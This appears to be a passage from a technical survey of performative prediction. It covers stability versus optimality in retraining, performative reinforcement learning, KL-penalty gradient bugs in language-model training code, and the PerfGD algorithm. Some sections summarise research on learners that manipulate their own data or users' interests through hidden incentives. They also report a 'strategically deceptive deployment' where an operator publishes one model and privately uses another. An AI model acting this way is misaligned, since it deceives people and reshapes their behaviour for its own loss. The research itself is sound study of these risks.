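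When the data jump as the decision changes, there may be no stable point. For example, suppose a forecast θ between 0 and 1 is scored by squared error, and the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Refitting θ to the latest outcome then makes it alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the operator choose at random among several decisions. In this example, small gradient steps eventually keep the forecast near 1/2. About half of the resulting outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so on the pooled data no single forecast does noticeably better than 1/2. More generally, they prove that for any distribution map, if an algorithm's average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed decision in hindsight, then a random draw from the decisions it made is approximately stable.

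Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding a stable decision is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. That makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

In some models, a penalty on predictions can keep retraining stable even when feedback is strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. Suppose the expected watch time, measured as a deviation from the average, is aq + bh, where q is the video's quality, h is the current prediction, and b is how strongly the prediction affects watch time. A least-squares refit with a penalty of δ times the square of the new prediction gives (aq + bh)/(1 + δ). Without the penalty, predictions usually grow without bound under repeated refitting once b reaches 1. With it, they converge whenever |b| < 1 + δ.

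For b = 3 and δ = 6, the predictions settle at aq/4, which ranks the videos by quality. Without the penalty, the only stable predictor is −aq/2, which ranks the best videos last. It is exactly right on average, because the platform gives little exposure to videos it predicts people won't watch. A predictor can therefore be stable and even accurate while producing a result that nobody wants. In this model, the operator can also calculate b and the stable predictor from three consecutive sets of predictions.

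### How far a stable point can be from the best one

With the 2θ² cost, the trader's risk is 4θ² + θ. The best decision is −1/8, with a risk of −0.0625, and the stable point is −1/6, with a risk of −0.0556. Retraining gets about 89 per cent of the available gain. The two points are 1/24 (about 0.042) apart, which is 25 times the standard error above. More data would bring the trader closer to the stable point but not to the best decision.

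Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable point and an optimal point is at most 2L_z ε/γ, where L_z is the most that the loss can change when the data point moves by one unit. If G is the distance, then

(γ/2)G² ≤ R(θ_O, θ_S) − R(θ_S, θ_S) ≤ R(θ_O, θ_S) − R(θ_O, θ_O) ≤ L_z ε G

The first inequality follows from strong convexity, because θ_S has the lowest loss on its own data. The second holds because the optimal point, θ_O, has the lowest risk. The last compares the loss of θ_O on two distributions at most εG apart. Dividing by γG/2 gives the bound.

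For the trader, the bound is 1, but the actual distance is only 0.042. Miller and colleagues construct a worse case, in which the loss is strongly convex but the only stable point maximizes the risk.

One can read their example as a platform that promotes a topic with strength θ. People's interest is z = εθ, the platform earns βθz, and promotion costs γθ²/2. The loss is the cost minus the earnings, so

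R(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Let γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, with θ between −10 and 10. The risk is −0.25θ², so the best decisions are 10 and −10, with a risk of −25, and the worst is 0. All the conditions for convergence hold, because ε is below γ/β = 1. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75. If the platform starts at 10, its risk rises from −25 to about −14, then to about −8, and continues to rise as the platform approaches θ = 0, the worst decision. The bound on the distance is 15, which is useless because no allowed decision is more than 10 from the stable point. Widening the range of θ can make the loss of performance arbitrarily large.

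The problem starts when ε passes γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. With interest held fixed at εθ, extra promotion earns βεθ per unit and costs γθ, so retraining cuts promotion whenever εβ < γ. But interest rises with promotion, so total earnings are εβθ², and their slope is 2εβθ, twice what the retraining platform counts. Once 2εβ exceeds γ, extra promotion earns more than it costs, and the risk curve bends downwards.

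Something similar holds well beyond this example. In one dimension, if the decoupled risk is smooth, the curvature of the risk is

R″(θ) = R₁₁ + 2R₁₂ + R₂₂

where the subscripts mark which argument of the decoupled risk one differentiates. Strong convexity makes R₁₁ at least γ, and smoothness and sensitivity together keep R₁₂ at or above −εβ. If R₂₂ isn't negative, the curvature is at least γ − 2εβ, so the risk is convex whenever ε ≤ γ/(2β). A convex risk has no false minima, and gradient descent with both terms can find the optimum.

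Miller and colleagues call the condition on R₂₂ mixture dominance. It requires that any fixed decision have an average loss on data from a deployment between θ and θ′ that is no higher than its average loss on the corresponding mixture of data from θ and data from θ′. The condition holds if the loss is convex in z and the decision shifts or stretches the data linearly. It also holds for yes-or-no outcomes whose probability is linear in θ. It can fail when a response levels off, for example if z = √θ and the loss is proportional to z.

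The threshold is a worst case. In the original running example, γ is 0, so the formula does not guarantee convexity, but the risk 2θ² + θ is convex because R₁₂ is +2. Miller and colleagues also describe an election forecast where a large predicted margin keeps voters at home, which shifts the real margin linearly. The forecast error is then linear in θ, so its square is convex however strongly voters react.

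### Retraining as gradient descent with an error

The direct term equals the full gradient minus the distribution term. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) therefore treats retraining in very small steps as gradient descent on the true risk, with the missing distribution term as an error in the gradient.

Suppose the risk curves upwards enough around a local minimum, and the error there is no larger than a small multiple of the distance to the minimum plus a constant δ. Retraining then approaches the minimum exponentially fast and afterwards stays within a distance proportional to δ. In the running example, the distribution term at the optimal point is −0.5, so the direct term is 0.5. The direct term has a slope of 2, so θ must move 0.25 from the optimal point before the direct term reaches zero.

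Leaving out the distribution term does no harm if the resulting error never pushes the decision toward a higher expected loss. Dong and colleagues call this condition performative alignment. In one dimension, it requires that the full gradient multiplied by the distribution term is zero or negative. For the trader, this product is 2θ(4θ + 1), which is negative between −0.25 and 0 and positive below −0.25, so the steps from 0 reduced the expected loss as far as −0.25 and then increased it. In the promotion example, alignment holds exactly when ε is at most γ/(2β).

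Leaving out the term can also change which of several minima training reaches. In another of their examples, the loss is half the squared error of a forecast θ, and the outcome is 1 with a probability that follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 as the forecast rises. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both come true, so both have zero risk. With their curve, retraining goes to 1 from any start above about 0.23, while following the full gradient leads to 1 only from starts above about 0.40. From a start of 0.3, retraining therefore ends at 1 and the full gradient leads to 0.

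### The case for leaving it out

The case for retraining is partly practical. An operator can check whether a point is stable using data from one deployment, without a model of how people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that retraining usually finds a stable point quickly if the distribution map is smooth, while finding an optimal point usually requires exploring the whole map.

A firm also loses little by leaving out the distribution term if its decisions can barely move people's data. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power P as the largest average distance that any decision available to it would move people's data. They prove that a single fit to existing data gives a risk within 4L_z P of the optimum.

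When a firm does have power, the distribution term rewards its decisions for changing people as well as for predicting them. An example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates this. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells it as a story about loans.

A lender forecasts that applicants in a stronger group will repay with probability 1/2 + θ and those in a weaker group with probability 1/2 − θ. The forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, so the actual probabilities are 1/2 + (μ + εθ) and 1/2 − (μ + εθ). Under squared-error loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33.

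The forecasts are correct at the stable point but too extreme at the optimal point, because extreme forecasts make each group's behaviour more certain and so easier to predict. As a result, the weaker group repays less often.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues show that a lender can do better still by publishing one model that applicants react to and privately using another. In this example, the lender would publish the most extreme forecasts, 0 and 100 per cent, and privately use accurate ones.

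| Lender's approach | Forecast used for the weaker group | Actual repayment in that group | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (stable point) | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Full gradient (optimal point) | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.1833 |
| Separate published model | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |

The lender's gain from steering is about 2 per cent of its risk in the second row and 15 per cent in the third. Steering also leads to more defaults among applicants in the weaker group. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also studied institutions that treat deception as harmful to themselves, perhaps because they fear losing users, and found that this restraint was not enough to protect people.

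Competition weakens the incentive. Hardt and colleagues consider C firms with the same loss, where each person picks one firm at random, so a single firm can move only 1/C of the population. As C grows, the equilibrium approaches a stable point. In the loan example, their model gives an equilibrium of μ/(1 − ε(1 + 1/C)), which is 0.33 for a monopoly, 0.29 for two lenders and 0.26 for ten. If the lenders collude, the equilibrium returns to 0.33. In this model, retraining makes a powerful firm act as though it had many competitors.

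### Whether retraining removes the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether learning algorithms ignore opportunities to make their own data easier to predict. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variation on the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make its task easier later.

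Plain stochastic gradient descent passed the test because it follows the gradient of the current loss, and the benefit of distorting the prediction comes only later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave the distorted prediction, even though the loss was the same. The outer loop compares learners by their losses on data they have already influenced, so it can favor learners whose influence on the data lowers their loss, even when no one computes the distribution term.

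The same thing happened in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to manipulate the environment by rotating learners through separate copies of it, so that each learner's successor would benefit from any manipulation. This brought behaviour close to normal in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed a related test in three of five runs without any outer loop.

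The argument for retraining has a serious weakness, since a company that retrains its models every week may still choose between versions by their results with live users. Leaving the term out of the gradient does little if that choice favors models that lower the loss by changing the data.

Removing a learner's incentive to cause a change does not prevent the change. Krueger and colleagues stress that a learner with no incentive to alter people's preferences also has no incentive to preserve them. In the loan example, the weaker group would repay 30 per cent of the time if the lender did not distinguish between groups, and retraining lowers its repayment rate to 25 per cent.

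The practical advantages of retraining also have limits. A lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that retraining on those cases alone can go wrong and lose its guarantee of convergence, although a modified objective keeps it within a bounded distance of the true stable point. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also cite work by Kabra and Patel in which retraining on limited data ends far from the optimum, or doesn't converge, under simple and realistic responses. Fybish and Susnjak warn that a stable point may be unfair as well as inefficient. In experiments by Izzo and colleagues, their method PerfGD, which estimates the missing term, reached lower risk than retraining.

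Much of the disagreement depends on what the loss measures. If it measures prediction error, a lower loss can mean that people have become more predictable, which few of them asked for. But changing the data may be the whole purpose when the loss measures something people care about. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. It works by helping drivers avoid the collisions it predicts, which makes its predictions false, and we would want its designers to count that effect.

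The shop is a case where leaving the term out helps nobody. At the stable price, the shopkeeper sells nothing and customers go without.

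## When the log-density derivative can be computed and when it cannot

We can sometimes compute the score ∇_θ log p_θ(z) without knowing the whole density, because any factor that doesn't depend on θ drops out of the score. This is why REINFORCE works without a model of the environment. We can compute the contribution of each remaining factor only if we know how it depends on θ.

### Policy gradients

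In reinforcement learning, let π_θ(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, P the probability of each next state, and ρ the distribution of the starting state. A trajectory τ, made up of the states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, then has probability

p_θ(τ) = ρ(s₀) · π_θ(a₀|s₀) P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π_θ(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Neither ρ nor P depends on θ, so the score contains only the policy's own probabilities:

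∇_θ log p_θ(τ) = Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

If G(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, the gradient of its average is E[G(τ) Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)]. This is the distribution term with reward in place of loss. The direct term is zero because the reward for a given trajectory doesn't depend on θ.

For example, suppose a shopkeeper picks each day's price at random, charging 2 (a sale) with probability θ and 3 otherwise. Customers buy 8 units on average on a sale day and 4 at full price, however often sales happen. Average revenue is 16 on sale days and 12 on other days, so expected revenue is 12 + 4θ and its slope is 4. The score is 1/θ on a sale day and −1/(1 − θ) on any other day. The average of revenue times score is

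θ · 16 · (1/θ) − (1 − θ) · 12 · 1/(1 − θ) = 16 − 12 = 4

The shopkeeper can estimate this from the till receipts and the value of θ, without any model of demand. However, the shopkeeper has to randomise the price, because a shop that always charged 3 would have no sale days to learn from.

### When the environment reacts to the policy

Suppose instead that customers notice how often sales happen and stock up less when sales are frequent. They buy 10 − 4θ units on a sale day and still buy 4 at full price. Expected revenue is now

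2θ(10 − 4θ) + 12(1 − θ) = 12 + 8θ − 8θ²

with slope 8 − 16θ. The best policy is to hold a sale on half of all days, which brings in 14 a day. The policy-gradient formula still compares revenue on the two types of day and gives 2(10 − 4θ) − 12 = 8 − 8θ, which is positive until θ reaches 1. A shopkeeper who follows it ends up with a permanent sale and a revenue of 12, no better than never having a sale. The missing part is −8θ, the revenue lost on sale days as customers get used to sales.

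At θ = 1/2, customers buy 8 units on a sale day, the same number as when they ignored the frequency of sales. The till receipts could therefore be identical in the two cases, even though the slope is 4 in one and 0 in the other.

Researchers call the general problem performative reinforcement learning. Both the transition probabilities P_θ and the reward r_θ may now depend on the deployed policy. If later rewards count for less by a discount factor γ per step, G is the discounted total Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t), and the gradient of its average is

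E[Σ_t γ^t ∇_θ r_θ(s_t, a_t)] + E[G Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)] + E[G Σ_t ∇_θ log P_θ(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)]

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives a gradient with these same parts. Only the middle part can be computed from trajectories alone. The part with ∇_θ r_θ is a direct term, but even that is unavailable here, because the agent observes rewards under the current policy and not how they would change under another. An agent that uses only the middle part is retraining, in the sense used earlier, and can at best expect to reach a stable policy.

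Most work in this area has accepted that. Debmalya Mandal and two co-authors set out the framework in 2023 and proved that a regularised form of retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough. Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extended this to a standard model for problems with very many states. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, proved that several agents, each following its own policy gradient, converge to an approximately stable equilibrium in a class of games.

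Two papers from late 2025 aim for the optimal policy instead. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the unknown derivatives by estimating the gradient from the values of slightly different policies. They add a bonus for randomness to the reward and prove that their algorithm reaches an optimal policy for this combined reward in polynomial time if the bonus is large enough relative to the environment's response, the response is smooth, and every policy visits every state often enough. A strongly reacting environment requires a large bonus, so the resulting policy may be far from the best one for the original reward.

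Basu and colleagues keep all the parts of the gradient and assume that the environment has a differentiable parametric form. Their algorithm, PePG, earned higher average returns than two retraining methods in their simulations. For one class of environments, they prove that PePG gets within ε + 1/(1 − γ) of the optimal value. With rewards between −1 and 1, every policy's value lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee allows a gap of half that range.

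Even stability is harder to reach here than in ordinary prediction. Farina and Perdomo showed that, for any distribution map, a random draw from a suitable sequence of decisions is approximately stable. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proves that this fails when transitions react to the policy. There is still a mixture of policies that passes a local test, which weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it. But an alternative policy may do well by visiting states that the deployed policies rarely reach. Mandal constructs an environment where some mixture passes the local test perfectly, but for every mixture there is an alternative policy that is better by at least a fixed amount.

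If the transition probabilities can vary only within a range ε_P, Mandal's algorithm reduces this remaining gap to the order of γε_P/(1 − γ)³. No algorithm that learns only from its own trajectories can guarantee a gap below the order of γε_P/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 these bounds differ by a factor of 100, so it is unclear how much better than Mandal's another algorithm could do.

### Dropping a term that one could compute

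A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software that runs it computes the probability of every token, so when the model is the policy, its score can be computed exactly. Even so, programmers have accidentally left out the distribution term.

Reinforcement learning raises a model's reward, for example by giving it 1 for each correct answer to a maths problem. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The standard penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

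KL(π_θ, π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))], with the text y drawn from π_θ

Here θ affects both the log-ratio and the distribution of y. The reference model doesn't depend on θ, so the derivative of the log-ratio is just ∇_θ log π_θ(y). The direct term is thus the average score, which is zero, and the distribution term is the whole gradient:

∇_θ KL = E[log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇_θ log π_θ(y)]

Machine learning software computes derivatives automatically by applying the chain rule to each step of a calculation. But it can't differentiate the step of drawing a random text, so it treats the sampled text as fixed. If a programmer averages the log-ratio over some sampled texts and asks for the derivative, the software returns an estimate of the direct term. This estimate is zero on average, so the intended penalty adds only noise.

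Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out that open-source projects such as TRL and Open Instruct differentiated sampled KL estimates in this way. The published pseudocode for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, does the same. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) also reports the mistake in many open-source implementations of the time.

The plain log-ratio, which practitioners call K1, is one of several estimates of the divergence in use. A popular alternative, K3, adds π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) − 1 to the log-ratio. The added term averages to zero and usually makes the estimate less noisy. K2 is half the square of the log-ratio.

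To compare the three, suppose a model gives only two answers, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reference model gives each with probability 0.5. Let θ be the log-odds of A under the model. The score is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

| Estimate | Average value | Direct term | Distribution term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| K2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 | 0.172 |
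| K3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 | 0.222 |

The true divergence is 0.193 and its slope is 0.222. Automatic differentiation gives the direct term, which matches the true slope only for K2, the one estimate whose average differs from the true divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reports the same pattern for the three estimates in general. Differentiating K3 gives the slope of KL(π_ref, π_θ), the divergence with its arguments swapped. The swapped divergence also pulls the model towards the reference, but its best trade-off with the reward is different.

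The penalty from K3 is accidental and comes entirely from a term that programmers added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos find that multiplying this term by a constant λ leaves the average value of the estimate unchanged but scales the penalty in proportion to λ. They call such implementations a bug and say that concurrent work by Zhang and colleagues treats them as a design choice.

How much this matters depends on how far the model moves from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with a weak penalty, differentiating K3 and using the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task in which the divergence starts out large. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but differentiating K3 made little progress.

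Many programs compute a penalty for each token separately, holding the preceding text fixed. This omits an early token's effect on the text that follows, and so on the later penalties. The correct gradient includes this effect by multiplying each token's score by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. Including it made the imitation training faster.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tests two places to put the estimate. Adding it to the loss gives the direct term, as above. Subtracting it from the reward, where the software doesn't differentiate it, gives the distribution term. For K1, subtracting it from the reward is enough to give the correct gradient, because the direct term is zero. For K3, the correct gradient requires putting the estimate in both places.

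Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems with four penalty strengths. Using K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, probably because of the added noise. With K3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every strength. One possible reason is that the distribution term for K3 has the wrong sign, as the table shows, and pushes the model away from the reference.

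K3 in the loss was stable but did worse than K1 in the reward. For the Qwen model at the weakest penalty, K1 in the reward scored about 6 per cent higher on maths tests and 19 per cent higher on science questions. For the Llama model, it scored 16 per cent higher on maths and 4 per cent higher on science. Weaker penalties also gave better results with either method, so some of these differences might come from the strength of the pull towards the reference rather than its direction.

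The repair is one line of code that multiplies log π_θ(y) by the log-ratio and treats the log-ratio as a constant. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a version that has the value of K3 but the gradient of K2. These repairs are possible only because the software can compute π_θ(y) for any θ.

### Why data from one deployment cannot settle it

In the running example, the trader's loss is θz and the price z is normal with mean 2θ + 1 and variance 1. At θ = −0.5 the mean is zero, so prices are standard normal. In a second market, prices are standard normal whatever the trader does.

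| At θ = −0.5 | Market that reacts | Market that never reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of prices | normal, mean 0, variance 1 | normal, mean 0, variance 1 |
| Direct term | 0 | 0 |
| Score at price z | 2z | 0 |
| Distribution term | −1 | 0 |
| Full gradient | −1 | 0 |

The trader deploys −0.5, collects n prices and computes an estimate g of the gradient by any method. Since the prices have the same distribution in both markets, so does g. For any number g, its distance from −1 plus its distance from 0 is at least 1. The average errors in the two markets therefore add up to at least 1, so the average error is at least 0.5 in at least one of them. This holds for every n, so collecting more prices doesn't help.

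The gradient could in fact be any number. Suppose the mean price is a(θ + 0.5) for some constant a. The prices at θ = −0.5 are again standard normal, but the risk is aθ(θ + 0.5), whose slope there is −a/2. The trader should raise θ if a = 2 and lower it if a = −2, even though the data are the same in both cases.

A better density estimate does not help either, because a single density contains no information about how it changes with θ. Even if the trader also knew that the decision only shifts prices, the score would be z times the rate at which prices shift with θ, and the trader would still not know that rate.

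A limit on how strongly the data respond to θ gives a range for the gradient. If the data move by at most ε per unit of θ, and the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of z, the distribution term is at most L_z ε in size. For the trader, L_z is 0.5, so a limit of ε = 2 puts the gradient between −1 and 1, which leaves its sign unknown.

Cyffers and colleagues call the missing piece "counterfactual extrapolation", which means specifying what the data would look like under decisions that nobody has deployed. In *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, Hikima and Takeda (2025) list methods that use the exact two-term formula and converge quickly, but rule them out when the distribution map is unknown.

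Deploying a few more decisions doesn't remove the problem by itself. Suppose the trader also tries θ = 0 and finds a mean price of 1. A mean of 2θ + 1 fits both deployments, but so does 2θ + 1 + cθ(θ + 0.5) for any c. The slope of the mean at −0.5 is then 2 − c/2, which again could be anything. The trader has to assume that the response is smooth. If the slope of the mean changes by at most M per unit of θ, the trader can estimate it from two deployments a distance h apart to within Mh/2, apart from sampling noise.

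Sometimes, however, a single deployment contains the necessary variation. The shopkeeper who chose prices at random could learn the effect of a sale because some days had one and others didn't, and customers reacted only to the day's price. Similarly, if a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and each person's outcome depends only on their own features and prediction, one could compare similar people who received different predictions.

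Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the effect of a prediction on outcomes is difficult to learn because an ordinary model gives identical people identical predictions. A school that always predicts the same chance of graduation for pupils with the same record never observes how those pupils do after a different prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite work that identifies conditions under which the effect can still be learned. But if outcomes also depend on the model as a whole, as when customers learn how often sales happen, variation within one deployment is not enough.

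### What extra knowledge would suffice

Kehrenberg and colleagues classify methods by what the operator can find out about the distribution map. Their four levels of access look like this in the running example:

| Level | What the operator has | What the trader has |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A limited number of samples from real deployments | Prices recorded at a few values of θ |
| 1b | A simulator that gives cheap samples for any θ but hides its workings | Simulated prices at as many values of θ as desired |
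| 2a | The response function φ(u; θ), with samples of the unaffected data u | The rule that each unit of θ adds 2 to every price |
| 2b | A formula for the density under every θ | The normal density with mean 2θ + 1 and variance 1 |

With either kind of level 2 access, the data from θ = −0.5 are enough to compute the distribution term. At level 2b, the score is 2z, and the average of −0.5z · 2z is −1. At level 2a, the trader doesn't need the density. Raising θ by one unit adds 2 to each price, and each unit of price changes the loss by θ = −0.5, so the distribution term is 2 × (−0.5) = −1. Anyone with level 2 access can also generate samples, and so can use methods designed for level 1.

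At level 1, the operator has to compare decisions and can estimate the gradient from the losses at slightly perturbed ones. This method requires little more than a smooth risk. Perturbations are easy to test in a simulator, but in the real world each one requires another deployment.

Operators rarely start with level 2 access, so most methods combine data from several deployments with an assumption about the response:

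- PerfGD assumes that the data always come from a known family of distributions, such as the normal, and estimates how the family's parameters move with θ.
- One can learn the derivative of the log-density directly from samples, without a formula for the density, if the density changes smoothly with θ.
- Methods that differentiate through the response of each data point assume that the operator knows the response function, or at least its form.
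- An operator can fit a model of the whole distribution map and find the best decision within it, on the assumption that the real map is close to one that the model can represent.

Knowing which parts of the data do not respond also helps. In the spam example, ordinary users write the same emails whatever the filter does, so the score is zero for every ordinary email. If the share of spam is fixed too, the operator only has to learn how spammers change their messages. Cyffers and colleagues use this kind of structure for classification problems in which only one of two classes responds and the class proportions stay fixed.

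A false assumption can go unnoticed. If the trader believes that each unit of θ adds 2 to the price, but the market never reacts, the trader will compute a gradient of −1 instead of 0. No test on the data from θ = −0.5 can reveal the mistake, since the assumed and actual markets produce the same prices there. The trader would have to deploy another decision and check whether the mean price moves as predicted.

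Published experiments rarely include such a check against reality. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of nobody who has deployed a series of models in the real world to record a distribution map. Doing so would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, so most researchers instead attach an invented response to a fixed dataset. Their tests can measure how well a method works when its assumption about the response is true, but not how often the assumption holds in real populations.

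## Assuming a family of distributions and estimating how its parameters move

In the running example, the score at a price z is 2(z − 2θ − 1). The factor z − 2θ − 1 comes from the shape of the normal distribution, and the 2 is the rate at which the mean price moves with the trader's decision θ. A trader who knows that prices are normal with variance 1, but knows nothing about how the market responds, is therefore missing only two numbers, the current mean and the rate at which it moves. The trader can estimate the mean from one deployment but needs at least two to estimate the rate.

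### Splitting the score

Suppose the data under θ have density p(z; f(θ)). We know the formula p(z; w) for every value of the parameters w, but we don't know the function f that gives the parameters for each decision. By the chain rule,

∇_θ log p(z; f(θ)) = J(θ)ᵀ ∇_w log p(z; w), taken at w = f(θ)

Here J(θ) is the Jacobian of f, a table of slopes with one row for each parameter of the family and one column for each component of the decision. It doesn't depend on z, so it comes out of the average:

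E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)] = J(θ)ᵀ E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇_w log p(z; w)]

The average on the right needs only data from the current deployment and the known formula. The population's response enters only through J.

The earlier shop calculation had this form. For Poisson sales with mean w, the known derivative is z/w − 1. At a price of 2 the mean is 6, and the average of −2z(z/6 − 1) is −2. The mean falls by 2 for each unit increase in price, so J = −2 and the distribution term is (−2)(−2) = 4, as before.

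The same method works for any exponential family, such as the normal, Poisson or Bernoulli distributions. Their densities have the form h(z) exp(w·T(z)) divided by a normalising constant, where T(z) is a fixed summary of the data point z. The derivative of the log density with respect to w is T(z) minus its average, so the distribution term is Jᵀ times the covariance between T(z) and the loss. Izzo and colleagues point out that standard methods can estimate w from a sample.

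### PerfGD step by step

Izzo and colleagues' algorithm, performative gradient descent or PerfGD, estimates J from the decisions that the operator has already deployed:

1. Make H ordinary retraining steps along the direct term. At each deployment, estimate f(θ) from the sample and store the estimate. For a normal distribution with known variance, the estimate is the sample mean.
2. Deploy the current decision θ_t, draw a new sample and estimate f(θ_t).
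3. Subtract θ_t from each of the last H decisions, and the estimate of f(θ_t) from each of the last H estimates. These differences form the columns of two matrices, Δθ and Δf.
4. For small moves, Δf ≈ J Δθ. Estimate J by multiplying Δf by the pseudoinverse of Δθ.
5. Use this J to compute the distribution term, add the direct term, take a gradient step and go back to step 2.

The pseudoinverse is a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. Here it gives the least-squares fit to the past differences and sets the slope to zero in any direction in which the past decisions did not vary. Izzo and colleagues require H to be at least d, because with fewer differences than components the slope would be fitted to noise.

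After a single retraining step from θ = 0, with a step size of 0.1 and samples so large that the means are exact, the trader's deployments go as follows:

| Deployed θ | Mean price | Estimated slope of the mean | Direct term | Distribution term | Next θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none yet | 1 | left out | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.16 |
| −0.16 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.68 | −0.32 | −0.196 |
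| −0.196 | 0.608 | 2 | 0.608 | −0.392 | −0.2176 |

From the second deployment on, each PerfGD step covers 40 per cent of the remaining distance to the optimal point, −0.25. Retraining would continue to −0.5. Both methods use one deployment per step.

### How far apart the decisions should be

With finite samples, the slope is the hardest part to estimate accurately. Suppose the trader deploys −0.55 and −0.45 and records 10,000 prices at each. Each sample mean has a standard error of 0.01, so their difference has a standard error of about 0.014. Dividing by the gap of 0.1 gives a standard error of about 0.14 on the slope, whose true value is 2. At θ = −0.5 the distribution term is −0.5 times the slope, so its standard error is about 0.07, compared with a full gradient of −1.

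The direct term at −0.5 is the mean price there. Because the response is linear, the average of all 20,000 prices estimates it with a standard error of 0.007, a tenth of the distribution term's. A trader who knew the score could estimate the distribution term from 10,000 prices with a standard error of 0.014. A trader who has to estimate the slope gets an error five times as large, even with twice as many prices.

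The gradient estimate gets noisier as the gap between deployments narrows. With deployments 0.02 apart, its standard error rises to about 0.35. This is a problem near the optimum, where gradient steps get shorter. In the table, the gap between successive decisions shrinks from 0.1 to 0.036. If the trader compared only the last two samples of 10,000, this would raise the standard error of the slope from 0.14 to 0.39.

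A wider gap costs the trader nothing because the mean price follows a straight line. On a curve, the line through two distant points can have a different slope from the curve at either of them. Izzo and colleagues bound the two errors together for a single parameter and a single past decision. Let each estimate of f be off by at most s, let the slope of f change by at most M per unit of θ, and let the estimated gradients lie between g and G in size. With step size η, successive decisions are then between gη and Gη apart, and the error in the slope is at most

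2s/(gη) + MGη/2

Shorter steps increase the first part, which is noise, and reduce the second, which is curvature. The best step size makes the two equal, and the bound is then 2√(sMG/g). If M, g and G are all 1 and s is 0.01, the best step size and the bound are both 0.2. Halving the bound requires estimates of f that are four times as accurate, which takes sixteen times as much data per deployment.

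Using more past decisions reduces the noise in the estimate but increases the error from curvature, because older decisions tend to be further from the current one. When the errors are random and the decisions move steadily in one direction, Izzo and colleagues find that the noise falls in proportion to H^(−3/2), where H is the number of past decisions used, while the curvature error grows in proportion to H.

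Izzo and colleagues' convergence theorem covers a one-dimensional normal distribution with fixed variance, a bounded loss and a convex risk. Under these conditions, PerfGD reaches a point where the gradient is small, but the error in f limits how small. They suggest that progress stops after a number of deployments proportional to s^(−4/5), which is about 40 for s = 0.01 if the constant is 1. The claim in their published abstract that PerfGD finds an optimal point depends on regularity assumptions about the risk. If the risk has several minima, PerfGD could end up near any of them.

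### Tests of PerfGD

Izzo and colleagues compared PerfGD with repeated gradient descent on simulated data, using a step size of 0.1 for both and repeating each experiment ten times. In a variant of the running example, the mean was √(1 + θ) instead of a linear function of θ. PerfGD used 500 points per deployment and a history of four decisions, and it reached the optimal point, −2/3. Repeated gradient descent moved towards the stable point, −1.

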